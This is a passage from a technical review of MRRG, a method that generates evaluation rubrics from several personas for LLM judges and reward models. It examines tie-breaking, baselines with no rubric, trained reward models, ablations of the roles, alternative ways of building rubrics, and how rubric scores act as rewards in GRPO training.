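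### How a longer rubric gains by breaking ties

The rule matters for MRRG because its rubrics are much longer than a single evaluator's, and longer rubrics produce ties less often. Suppose each criterion independently has a 15% chance of being met by only one of the two answers. The chance that no criterion separates the answers is then 0.85⁷, or 32%, with 7 criteria and 0.85²⁵, or 1.7%, with 25.

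Two answers can also tie because the criteria that separate them cancel out. To account for this, suppose all criteria have equal weight and each criterion that separates the answers favours the better one 60% of the time. The criteria in both rubrics are then equally good, and the rubrics differ only in how many criteria they have.

| | 7 criteria | 25 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer scores higher | 35.9% | 54.9% |
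| Worse answer scores higher | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Tie | 42.5% | 19.7% |
| Accuracy if ties are errors | 35.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy if ties earn half a point | 57.2% | 64.7% |

If ties count as errors, the longer rubric gains 19 points. If they count as half correct, it gains 7.6. So in this example, less than half of the apparent improvement is real. Tossing a coin whenever the 7-criterion rubric tied two answers would bring it to 57.2%, which is higher than the 54.9% from adding 18 useful criteria and counting the remaining ties as errors.

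Under the strict rule, a criterion unrelated to quality, such as the length of the first sentence, raises accuracy if it mostly affects pairs that would otherwise tie. This makes it hard to interpret the difference between 56.5% and 74.8% for GPT-OSS-120B on JudgeBench. Ties would account for the entire difference if the weaker rubric tied on 24% of pairs, MRRG never tied, and both were equally accurate on the pairs they separated.

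That is an extreme case, and real criteria are correlated, so additional ones break fewer ties than the table suggests. Rubric length also can't fully explain MRRG's advantage, since pooling five single-evaluator rubrics from Qwen2.5-3B gave 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.1% for MRRG. But two of those five rubrics may contain nearly the same criteria, which would leave the same pairs tied. Reporting the tie rate for each method, or breaking every tie with a coin toss, would show how much of MRRG's advantage comes from better judgement.

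Counting ties as errors is defensible because it rewards rubrics that break ties correctly, which is useful to someone who wants to show a user the better of two answers. But it also rewards rubrics that break ties at random, since some of their choices will be right by chance.

A judge can also give tied scores to answers it could tell apart by comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the two answers directly, 3.9% tied. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied on separate scores, the reference labels favoured one answer, and direct comparison agreed with the labels on 78.5% of these.

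Landesberg used overall marks rather than rubrics, and 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But MRRG also scores each answer separately, so it may discard similar information. A remedy that needs little extra computation would be to ask the judge for a direct comparison only when the rubric scores tie. This would bring back some sensitivity to the order of the answers, but only for those pairs.

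### The question about "huli"

Fu and colleagues give an example of a tie in which a user asks, "What is huli?" Both answers explain that it is a Hawaiian word for turning. The better one adds that "huli huli" is a way of grilling marinated meat and says that the word may mean something else in other Pacific languages. The worse one claims that "huli" can also mean playful mischief and mentions laulau, an unrelated Hawaiian dish. According to Fu and colleagues, the single-evaluator rubric gave both answers the same score, while the multi-role rubric gave the better one a higher score. (The table that presents the example labels the worse answer as the one "preferred" by the single-evaluator rubric, which doesn't match a tie.)

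The single-evaluator rubric has six criteria with a total weight of 13. One (weight 3) requires accurate and verifiable information, and another (weight 2) requires the answer to avoid unrelated information. A careful judge should have failed the worse answer on both. The rubric therefore covers the faults that Fu and colleagues point out, and the tie more likely occurred because the judge missed them.

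The multi-role rubric has ten criteria with a total weight of 24. Several of them overlap, covering unsupported or misleading claims, irrelevant details, overconfidence about a word with several meanings, and failure to separate the main idea from tangents. Each gives the judge another chance to detect the dubious claim about mischief. This supports the suggestion that near-duplicate criteria help an unreliable judge. It is weaker evidence that the roles added something the single evaluator had missed, since the single-evaluator rubric also covers multiple meanings.

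Neither answer mentions the Huli, a large ethnic group in Papua New Guinea, though a person who asks "What is huli?" may well have read about them. This is the most obvious omission, and neither rubric would catch it, because the criteria about ambiguity don't name any particular meaning and an answer can pass by listing a few others. Playing five roles didn't lead the generator to add a criterion that requires mentioning the Huli.

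### Judges without a rubric

All three methods compared with MRRG also use generated rubrics, so the results don't show whether a developer should use a generated rubric at all. Testing that would mean asking the same model which of the same two answers is better, without giving it a rubric. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored almost 13 points higher on JudgeBench without a rubric than with one written from the prompt alone. A method can therefore beat a basic rubric by more than ten points and still be no better than using no rubric.

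Yue and colleagues made the same comparison on RewardBench 2, again leaving out the ties domain. Qwen3-8B's own rubrics lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 50.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics barely changed its average, which went from 68.3% to 68.7%, but there were large differences between domains.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no rubric | With its own rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1% | 65.0% |
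| Staying on topic | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Safety | 68.0% | 60.9% |

The rubrics helped most with precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter, probably because the prompt states the requirement and the rubric only has to make sure the judge checks it. The judge did better without a rubric on safety and factuality. A generator that hasn't seen the answers can't predict which false claim one of them will contain.

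Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek classify 200 of Qwen3-8B's failures from each domain. The most common faults were missing criteria (34.2% of cases) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). They attribute both faults to writing the rubric from the prompt alone. MRRG's generator also sees a sample answer, so it should have these problems less often, but the sample isn't one of the answers being compared.

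The one comparison available for MRRG itself is rough. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric was right on 85.4% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, while the same model with MRRG scored 74.8%. If these scores are taken at face value, the model judges better without the rubric, although MRRG recovers much of the accuracy lost with a single-evaluator rubric.

However, the two figures come from different test procedures, which can affect scores a lot. GPT-4o without a rubric scored 66.7% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests, 11 points higher than in Shen and colleagues' tests. The gap between GPT-OSS-120B with and without MRRG is about the same size. Norman and colleagues also exclude ties from their accuracy figure. This probably makes little difference for GPT-OSS-120B, since their chance-corrected measure of agreement suggests that the model declared very few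 ties.

MRRG's prompt gives another reason to take the gap seriously, because it instructs the judge to consider only the criterion and not to use "external knowledge". JudgeBench includes problems in mathematics and law, where the natural way to find the right answer is to solve the problem. If the criterion is "Does the response calculate the total correctly?", a judge that follows the prompt literally can check whether the working looks consistent, but it shouldn't use what it knows to spot a wrong formula. A judge without a rubric has no such restriction. An easy experiment would be to remove the instruction about external knowledge and run the test again.

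RubricBench has a suitable design for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested each judge with no rubric, a self-written rubric and a human rubric, keeping the model, prompts and sampling settings the same. Adding MRRG as a fourth condition would show whether it beats having no rubric and how close it comes to the human rubrics.

Yue and colleagues propose replacing question-specific rubrics with a reusable guide for each domain, which explains how to compare answers and which qualities take priority. A model writes several versions from 100 labelled cases, and the version that produces the best judgments on those cases is used for every question in the domain. These guides raised Qwen3-8B's score on the five domains of RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%.

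Labelled examples give the guides an advantage over MRRG, which uses none. With its guide, DeepSeek's accuracy on safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, perhaps mainly because the guide showed it which refusals this benchmark counts as correct. But 100 labels per domain isn't many, and the guide needs no further generator calls. A developer who can afford the labels should probably try a guide before using five roles on every question.

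### Trained reward models

The comparison also lacks a reward model trained on preference data. Malik and colleagues published scores for many such models when they introduced RewardBench 2 in 2025. The following table combines some of those scores with later ones from Yue and colleagues, which have an asterisk because they exclude the ties domain.

| Scorer | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
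| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge, no rubric | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MRRG | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted judge, no rubric | 68.3%* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MRRG | 65.3% |
| RRM-32B | Trained to reason before judging | 60.2%* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MRRG | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge, no rubric | 57.0%* |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason before judging | 47.3%* |

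The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters, but it scores almost ten points higher than MRRG does with a model of about 120 billion. It also needs one pass for each answer, whereas MRRG needs 15 to 35 judge calls. A developer who can use such a model for general-purpose ranking has little reason to choose MRRG for its accuracy or compute requirements. The Skywork score dates from 2025, so the best trained models may well be further ahead by now.

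MRRG compares better with models trained to write out their reasoning before they judge. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 12 points higher than RM-R1, which started from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Part of that difference could come from the ties domain or other details of the test.

Papers that include the ties domain may still score it differently. A typical question is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The official score from Malik and colleagues has two parts. The first is whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so a scorer shouldn't strongly prefer "red" to "green". Fu and colleagues describe only the first part. A long rubric could do badly on the second, because stylistic criteria that break ties between a right and a wrong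 answer will also separate two right answers.

MRRG still has the advantages of needing no preference data and of showing which criteria an answer failed. The Skywork model's weakest domain was precise instruction following, where it was right only 66.3% of the time, and DeepSeek's rubrics helped most on this kind of task. A developer could therefore use a trained model to judge general quality and add a rubric to check explicit requirements.

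### Correct answers and preferred answers

MRRG is meant for open-ended tasks, but JudgeBench labels the objectively correct answer in each pair as better. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so they are likely to be similar in style. For a multiple-choice question about the law of evidence, the linguist's criteria about tone and the user's criteria about wasted time have no direct connection with the label. They can help if clear answers are also more often correct, or by breaking ties at random. MRRG's JudgeBench result is therefore only indirect evidence that its roles capture what people want from a letter or from career advice.

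A judge that spots errors well may not predict human preferences well. Among the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores were close together, so small differences could move a model several places, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of 15. JudgeBench is also becoming too easy for the best judges. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, both without a rubric.

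In RewardBench 2's mathematics and precise-instruction domains, one answer is right and the others are wrong. The prompts that test staying on topic are closer to everyday requests, but Malik and colleagues made the worse answers by having a model respond to a slightly altered prompt. A rubric can succeed there by checking whether the answer addresses the original request, without weighing one good answer against another.

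Of the three benchmarks, PPE is closest to MRRG's purpose, because it includes votes from people who asked their own questions. GPT-OSS-120B also had its lowest score on PPE, 57.8%, well below the roughly 67% that Shen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B without a rubric on PPE's human preference pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels about as often as GPT-4o did (83.3% and 83.2%), so it isn't an especially poor judge of preferences.

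Ties may be part of the reason. If 20% of the pairs tied, a score of 57.8% would mean that the rubric was right on 72% of the rest. The roles may also produce criteria that reward things voters don't, such as caveats and evidence. Comparing the tied answers directly would help with the ties, but fixing the criteria would require changing the roles.

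## Finding out whether the roles add anything

Changing the roles makes sense only if they are the reason MRRG does better than a single evaluator. Compared with one general prompt, MRRG uses five viewpoints, produces more criteria and makes five generator calls instead of one. Any of these changes could raise accuracy. If the extra calls or criteria are responsible, a developer could run one plain prompt five times, without roles such as educator and linguist.

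Extra calls can help even without a change of viewpoint, because a model's output varies between runs. A general evaluator might omit the $900 from one list of criteria for the tenant's email and include it in the next, so pooling several lists makes such omissions less likely. Extra criteria also help by breaking ties and giving an unreliable judge model more chances to detect a fault. Fu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a general evaluator has blind spots that persist however often one runs it, and that a role description can remove them.

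### Five runs of the same evaluator

To test this, Fu and colleagues ran the single-evaluator prompt five times, joined the lists and deleted exact duplicates, as in MRRG. They also tested each role's list on its own. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of their five models, wrote all the rubrics and judged with them. The prompt included a sample answer for every row in this table.

| Source of the criteria | Generator calls | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
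|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Domain expert | 1 | 33.0% | 44.5% |
| Educator | 1 | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| AI researcher | 1 | 33.9% | 42.0% |
| Linguist | 1 | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| Single evaluator | 1 | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Single evaluator, five runs | 5 | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| All five roles | 5 | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Running the single evaluator five times instead of once added 3.6 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.2 on JudgeBench. Replacing the single run with all five roles added 10.9 and 14.2. Repetition therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the remaining 7.3 and 10.0 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining gap on JudgeBench is 35 of 350 pairs, or about 2.6 standard errors assuming the two scores are independent, and the gap on RewardBench 2 is more than four standard errors.

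The individual roles are not better evaluators than the general one. All five scored lower than the general evaluator on RewardBench 2, and their average on JudgeBench was 41.0%, compared with 40.9% for the general evaluator. But pooling the roles raised their average scores by 16.4 points on RewardBench 2 and 14.1 on JudgeBench, far more than the gain from pooling five general lists instead of using one. This is the best evidence in the study for using roles, because pooling should help more when the lists omit different things.

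Another possible explanation is list length. The role lists are probably shorter than the general ones and so tie more often, so the roles may have started from lower scores and had more to gain. Ties could also affect the comparison between the two pools. The ten-point gap on JudgeBench would close if ties counted as half correct and the repeated rubrics tied on 20 percentage points more of the pairs than the role rubrics did.

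### Equal calls, unequal lists

The control equalises the number of generator calls but not the number of different concerns in the rubric. For the tenant's email, five general runs would probably keep producing criteria about a complete email, a polite tone and the $900. Deleting exact duplicates would also shorten this pool more than MRRG's, since five runs of one prompt are more likely to repeat a sentence than single runs of five different prompts. Fu and colleagues don't report the size of either pool or the sampling temperature, which controls how much the five runs differ.

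A small calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the general evaluator has 12 possible concerns for a question and picks six at random in each run. Five runs produce 30 criteria but cover only 11.6 different concerns on average, and more runs can't raise the total above 12. Now suppose each role also has 12 concerns, six shared by all the roles and six of its own. If five roles each picked six at random, their 30 criteria would cover about 21 different concerns on average.

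In this example the roles help by producing more distinct criteria, so "different viewpoints" and "more criteria" are partly the same explanation. To test whether a simpler prompt could achieve the same breadth, a developer could show the general evaluator its list so far and ask what is missing, which would also take five calls. The remaining gap may also come from the 38 concerns that people wrote into the role templates, which the repeated evaluator didn't receive.

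Generalising from a 3B model is also risky. With the four larger models, MRRG beat one run of the single evaluator by 8.5 to 11.3 points on RewardBench 2 and by 6.3 to 21.8 on JudgeBench, but the study has no repeated runs for these models. If repetition helped the single evaluator as much with GPT-OSS-120B as it did with the 3B model, MRRG's 7.0-point lead on JudgeBench would shrink to less than 3 points, or about ten pairs.

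### Leaving out one role

Fu and colleagues also removed one role at a time and repeated the test on several models. Accuracy usually changed only moderately. Removing a role that did well alone tended to lower accuracy more, but the best role differed between models. They conclude that MRRG doesn't depend critically on any one role, which is useful to a developer who wants to make one fewer call.

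The result is weaker evidence that each viewpoint matters. If the linguist covered an aspect of quality that the other roles missed, removing the linguist should cause a clear loss wherever that aspect affects the label. A small loss means that other roles cover the linguist's concerns or that the benchmarks hardly reward them. The second explanation is quite likely for JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness.

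Any large pool of correlated criteria also loses little when it shrinks by a fifth. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier yields 3.05 effective independent criteria for a pool of 25 and 2.99 for a pool of 20. The same would happen if all 25 came from a single evaluator.

Replacing a role would be more informative than removing it, because the rubric would stay roughly the same length. For example, a developer could swap the linguist's list for a second list from the user. If accuracy stayed the same, the method would need a fifth list, but that list would not have to come from a linguist.

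### The map of criteria

To show what the roles add, Fu and colleagues plotted each criterion as a point using t-SNE, which places texts with similar numerical representations close together on a two-dimensional map. The roles' criteria cover most of the areas that the single evaluator's criteria occupy, and extend into areas where the single evaluator has few or none.

This fits the idea that roles fill blind spots, but the map has no suitable control. Five lists contain more points than one, so they would cover more of the map even if they came from the same prompt. A map of the five repeated runs would show how much of the spread comes simply from having more points. Distances on a t-SNE map are also unreliable beyond close neighbours, so the size of an empty area means little.

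New wording can also look like a new concern, because the templates use different vocabularies. "Does the response avoid creating a misconception?" may end up far from "Does the response avoid misleading statements?" although the two test nearly the same thing. Other criteria may be new but useless. For example, a criterion about the quality of academic citations would be far from the rest of the tenant's rubric but wouldn't help a tenant. Finding out whether the new areas matter would require checking whether people's own criteria fall in them.

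### How roles change a judge

Most experiments with roles use models to score answers rather than write criteria. The closest to the repeated-evaluator control is a test of ChatEval by Chan and colleagues (2023), in which two agents shared the same role description, "an Annotator". With this setup, ChatGPT did no better than it had alone, so the gain from discussion disappeared. Agreement corrected for chance was slightly lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.27 for the single agent.

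The number of agents and turns stayed the same, so extra calls can't explain the benefit of different roles. But that benefit was only five questions. Chan and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely reply almost every time. Two agents with the same description therefore had little chance to disagree, so repetition was unlikely to help.

Different roles may work simply because they vary the output, which would fit the success of the random juries in the courtroom experiments. If the same is true of writing criteria, seemingly unrelated roles, such as a beekeeper and a retired sailor, might widen the tenant's rubric about as much as an educator and a linguist.

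Letting roles talk to each other can make verdicts less consistent. *Judging with Many Minds* tests a setup in which a judge gives a verdict, a critic responds, and the judge may revise the verdict. It measures consistency as how often the final verdict stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them. When a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played both parts, one round of debate reduced consistency after a swap from 77.2% to 69.6%, and after padding from 73.6% to 65.4%. Two more rounds barely changed either figure. With DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, consistency after a swap fell to 59.4%.

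The study attributes these drops to stronger bias. However, its prompt encourages the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable even when the order and length of the answers stay the same. Running the debate twice on the unchanged question would separate bias from ordinary variation. Bias fell when a "meta-judge" instead read several independent verdicts and wrote its own. MRRG is closer to this arrangement than to a debate.

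A role can also shift scores without improving judgement. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had six models mark 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria. It compared a single judge against a strict role, a lenient role and pairs of judges who discussed their marks over several rounds.

| Judge | Mean mark, essays | Mean mark, summaries | Rank correlation with people, essays | Rank correlation with people, summaries |
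|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Strict role alone | 2.73 | 3.67 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Lenient role alone | 3.57 | 4.23 | 0.478 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 3.96 | 0.451 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 3.83 | 0.424 | 0.409 |

The strict role gave much lower marks but ranked the texts almost as well as the single judge, and the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. When the strict and lenient judges discussed their marks, the strict one had more influence. The pairs' marks ended up below the midpoint of the two judges' separate averages, which was 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries. The discussion also produced worse rankings than either role alone.

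Song and colleagues say that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect, but they measure both effects relative to the human marks. Relative to the single judge, the lenient role raised the average by 0.23 for essays and 0.29 for summaries, while the strict role lowered it by 0.61 and 0.26. The two effects were therefore about the same size on summaries, perhaps because the single judge was already told to be a "strict" evaluator for that task. The paper's conclusion that the strict role dominates a discussion still holds, because it is based on the midpoint.

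They mainly blame the opposing roles for the loss of accuracy, and on summaries two neutral judges were indeed about as accurate as one. On essays, though, even the neutral pair's rank correlation fell from 0.504 to 0.451, so discussion itself also reduced accuracy. When they gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, none of the four pairings they tried had a smaller error than the best single judge.

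MRRG's roles don't interact, so none can dominate in this way, but strictness still matters. A demanding persona may write criteria that most answers fail, which lowers scores without improving the ranking. MRRG's benchmark tests measure only the ranking, so showing that a role changes a model's output does not yet show that it adds useful judgement.

There is little evidence that the roles' criteria match those of the real groups they represent. Fu and colleagues don't compare the educator's criteria with criteria from teachers, or the user's with criteria from people who asked similar questions. The finance results from Wang and colleagues suggest that any match would be closest in familiar occupations.

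### Other ways to widen a rubric

The obvious alternative to using several roles is to use several models. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to build rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each write criteria after reading a reference answer, and another model call merges the lists and resolves conflicts. The generator then compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an edge case efficiently.

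The rubrics are long, averaging more than 30 criteria for medical and writing prompts. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored only about 0.6 on average, which leaves models room to improve. Li and colleagues also regenerated the rubrics for the medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Training Qwen3-14B on the new rubrics instead of the old ones raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. GPT-4o wrote the old rubrics, while the new ones come from stronger models and a different procedure, so it is unclear how much of this large gain comes from combining models.

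*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a similar arrangement for questions about images. Several frontier models propose criteria independently, and a merging step produces the final list. Across three training sets, the rubric reward raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over a reward that only checks the final answer. The comparison does not include a rubric written by a single model, so it is stronger evidence for detailed rewards in general than for using several models to write the rubric.

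Chasing the Tail, the baseline that contrasts good answers with better ones, helped a little with strong generators. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it beat one-pass rubrics with sample answers by 0.4 to 1.7 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. In Fu and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, switching to it from the single evaluator with a sample lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 40.3% to 21.3% but raised Qwen2.5-32B's from 54.9% to 59.4%. The generator must identify why one good answer is better than another, so a small model may add mistaken criteria in each revision. But the two GPT-OSS models also did slightly worse with the method on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

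RRD, the method by Shen and colleagues, treats a criterion as too broad if more than two of the eight sample answers meet it. A model then splits it into finer ones. For the tenant's email, "asks for the money back" might become "states the full $900" and "gives a date for repayment". RRD also filters out overlapping criteria and rejects a new criterion if it favours an answer by the much weaker Llama 3-8B over one by GPT-4o. Over three rounds, the rubrics grow from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20.

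With RRD's rubrics, weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.2 points higher on JudgeBench and 6.5 points higher on PPE than with one-pass rubrics that also used sample answers. The PPE gain is convincing because it amounts to about 660 more correct judgements out of 10,200 pairs. But RRD also nearly tripled the rubric's length, so, as with MRRG, a single request for 20 criteria might have done as well. RRD does have an advantage over roles, because it uses actual answers to decide where a rubric needs more detail.

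Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tried to control for the number of calls. Their generator divides overall quality into broad dimensions, then divides each dimension until it reaches individual criteria. They compared this tree with a flat list from one call, and with repeated flat lists that used as many calls as the tree. Two judge models compared the resulting criteria with expert criteria for 1,500 prompts from HealthBench and RubricBench.

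| Method | Coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Coverage, Llama 3.1-405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One flat list | 52.2% | 42.1% |
| Repeated flat lists, averaged | 56.8% | 41.1% |
| Tree | 57.4% | 43.9% |

The tree had the highest coverage in both columns, beating the repeated lists by 0.6 and 2.8 points. But Qian and colleagues averaged the coverage of the repeated lists instead of pooling their criteria. The average estimates how much one typical list covers. The pooled lists would cover at least as much as the best single list, so they might have beaten the tree. Averaging also shouldn't change the expected coverage much, yet it moved the DeepSeek figure by 4.6 points, more than the tree's lead in either column.

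Their finished method adds checks on each criterion's wording and on how it separates sample answers. On JudgeBench, it scored 64.3%, compared with 63.1% for the same judge without a rubric, a difference of four pairs. The gain was larger on RewardBench 2's questions about staying on topic, at 85.6% compared with 79.8%.

*Rubricon* gives the most useful breakdown because it reports the effect of each stage. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the pipeline keeps the one whose criteria best separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, then tries to improve it. The scores below are rank correlations with expert rubrics, averaged over four benchmarks.

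| Stage | Criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Add criteria from the other four drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Add missing requirements from the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Add faults found in deliberately poor answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Add omissions found in answers written to pass | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

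Looking for faults in answers helped, but filling gaps from the other drafts didn't. The model writes poor answers whose faults the current rubric might miss. A reviewer who sees the task and one answer, but not the rubric, lists what is wrong with the answer. Another call then turns any fault the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. The next stage works the same way, but with an answer meant to satisfy every criterion. For the tenant's rubric, the model might write a polite email that falsely accuses the landlord of faking the stain. A reviewer would probably object to the accusation, and the rubric would gain a criterion that none of the five roles wrote.

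The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since the average gives the 28 professional tasks as a group the same influence as the 1,704 medical ones. The table also appears to conflict with the earlier result that pooling all five drafts helped, but that pool kept every repetition, while the gap-filling stage added only about three criteria that a model considered new. Repeated drafts may therefore help mainly by averaging out random variation in wording, weights and the judge's verdicts, and rarely by adding new concerns. Some of MRRG's improvement could come from the same averaging.

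Extra computation doesn't seem to be enough without a good procedure. The study also gave GPT-5.1 a coding agent's tools and let it construct rubrics without a prescribed procedure. These rubrics' average correlation across the four benchmarks was 0.318, lower than that of a typical first draft.

### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would separate the effects of the role, the written guidance and the number of distinct criteria. Each condition below uses five generator calls and the same sample answer.

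| Condition | What the generator receives in each call |
|---|---|
| Repeated evaluator | The general prompt |
| Evaluator with a checklist | The general prompt and all 38 concerns from the role templates |
| Evaluator asked for gaps | The general prompt, the list so far and a request for new concerns only |
| Bare roles | A role name, such as "linguist", with no list of concerns |
| Full roles | MRRG's five templates |
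| Several models | The general prompt, sent to a different model each time |

If bare roles beat the repeated evaluator, the viewpoint itself adds something. If the checklist does as well as the full roles, the benefit comes from the 38 concerns, and a developer can put them in one prompt. The evaluator that is asked for gaps is perhaps the strongest alternative to roles, since its prompt requests breadth directly. Adding a condition with five irrelevant personas would show whether any variation in the prompt is enough to produce the benefit.

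Researchers could equalise the lists by grouping paraphrases without knowing which condition produced them, keeping one criterion from each group and drawing 15 at random from each pool. Repeating the draw several times would reduce the effect of chance. All criteria should have equal weight in this comparison, because the roles may assign the top weight more often. Researchers should also compare the full pools, because producing a larger number of useful criteria from five calls is an advantage that random samples of 15 would hide.

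The same judge model should score every condition, including one without a rubric. Ties should count as half a point, and the tie rate should be reported separately. At least three generators of different sizes should write the rubrics, and none of them should also be the judge.

The test should also measure how many expert criteria, such as those in HealthBench and RubricBench, each pool covers, because accuracy alone won't show whether the roles add criteria that would otherwise be missed. People should do at least some of the matching between the pools and the expert criteria, because the two judge models Qian and colleagues used gave coverage figures 10 to 16 points apart for the same lists.

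JudgeBench is too small for this experiment. If two methods reach different verdicts on 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.4 points with JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so the experiment could easily miss a real advantage of 3 points. The standard error falls to 1.3 points with RubricBench's 1,147 pairs and to 0.4 points with the 10,200 human preference pairs that Shen and colleagues used from PPE. Scoring both answers on 15 criteria takes about 34,000 judge calls per condition on RubricBench and 306,000 on PPE. A sensible plan would be to run all six conditions on RubricBench and only those with the closest results on PPE.

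## Using the rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning

A rubric that ranks two finished answers correctly may still train a model badly. During training, it has to distinguish between several answers from the same model, which are often similar, and keep doing so as the model improves. Fu and colleagues use the pooled rubric's unmodified score as the reward and train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

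### How GRPO works

For each prompt, one round of GRPO has five steps:

1. The policy samples a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge model checks every rollout against the prompt's rubric, which the generator wrote once before training.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage.
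5. It updates the policy so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of rollout i is therefore

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where Sᵢ is its rubric score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four emails to the tenant's landlord score 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.166, so the advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The third email becomes slightly less likely, although in a weaker group the same score of 0.60 would have made it more likely. (Some training software, such as the trainer behind *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the sample standard deviation, which would make all four advantages 13% smaller.)

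Two safeguards keep the updates small. The first removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in a single round. The second penalizes the policy for drifting far from the original model.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if the best email in a group cites an invented law, training makes that citation more likely too. The judge's verdicts show which criterion the email failed, but the policy learns only from the total score, so these verdicts help the developer more than the policy. The policy can still learn to leave the law out, because emails without it score higher on average over many groups.

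### Why the scores have to differ

If all the rollouts in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens more often as the policy improves. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all eight get the same verdict on a criterion is under 1% when the policy meets the criterion half the time, 43% when it meets it 90% of the time, and 92% when it meets it 99% of the time. The policy may never learn anything from a criterion such as "keep a polite tone", since most models are polite from the start.

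As with pairs of answers, a long rubric produces fewer ties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a prompt's criteria into one all-or-nothing requirement, and in about two thirds of the groups, all rollouts then received the same reward. A pass rate of 5% or 95% would produce that many ties in groups of eight rollouts.

Avoiding ties isn't enough, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. Suppose seven of eight rollouts meet every criterion and the last misses only one, a minor point of polish. Its advantage is about −2.6, the same as if it had scored zero. It would get the same advantage if the judge had marked that criterion as missed by mistake. Late in training, when most rollouts meet most criteria, more of the signal may come from details and judging errors.

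Dr. GRPO, a variant used by Shen and colleagues, omits the division, so small gaps lead to small updates. It also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which in ordinary GRPO softens the penalty per token for long bad answers. But omitting the division has risks too. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. On average over five runs, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format with ordinary GRPO, compared with none without the division.

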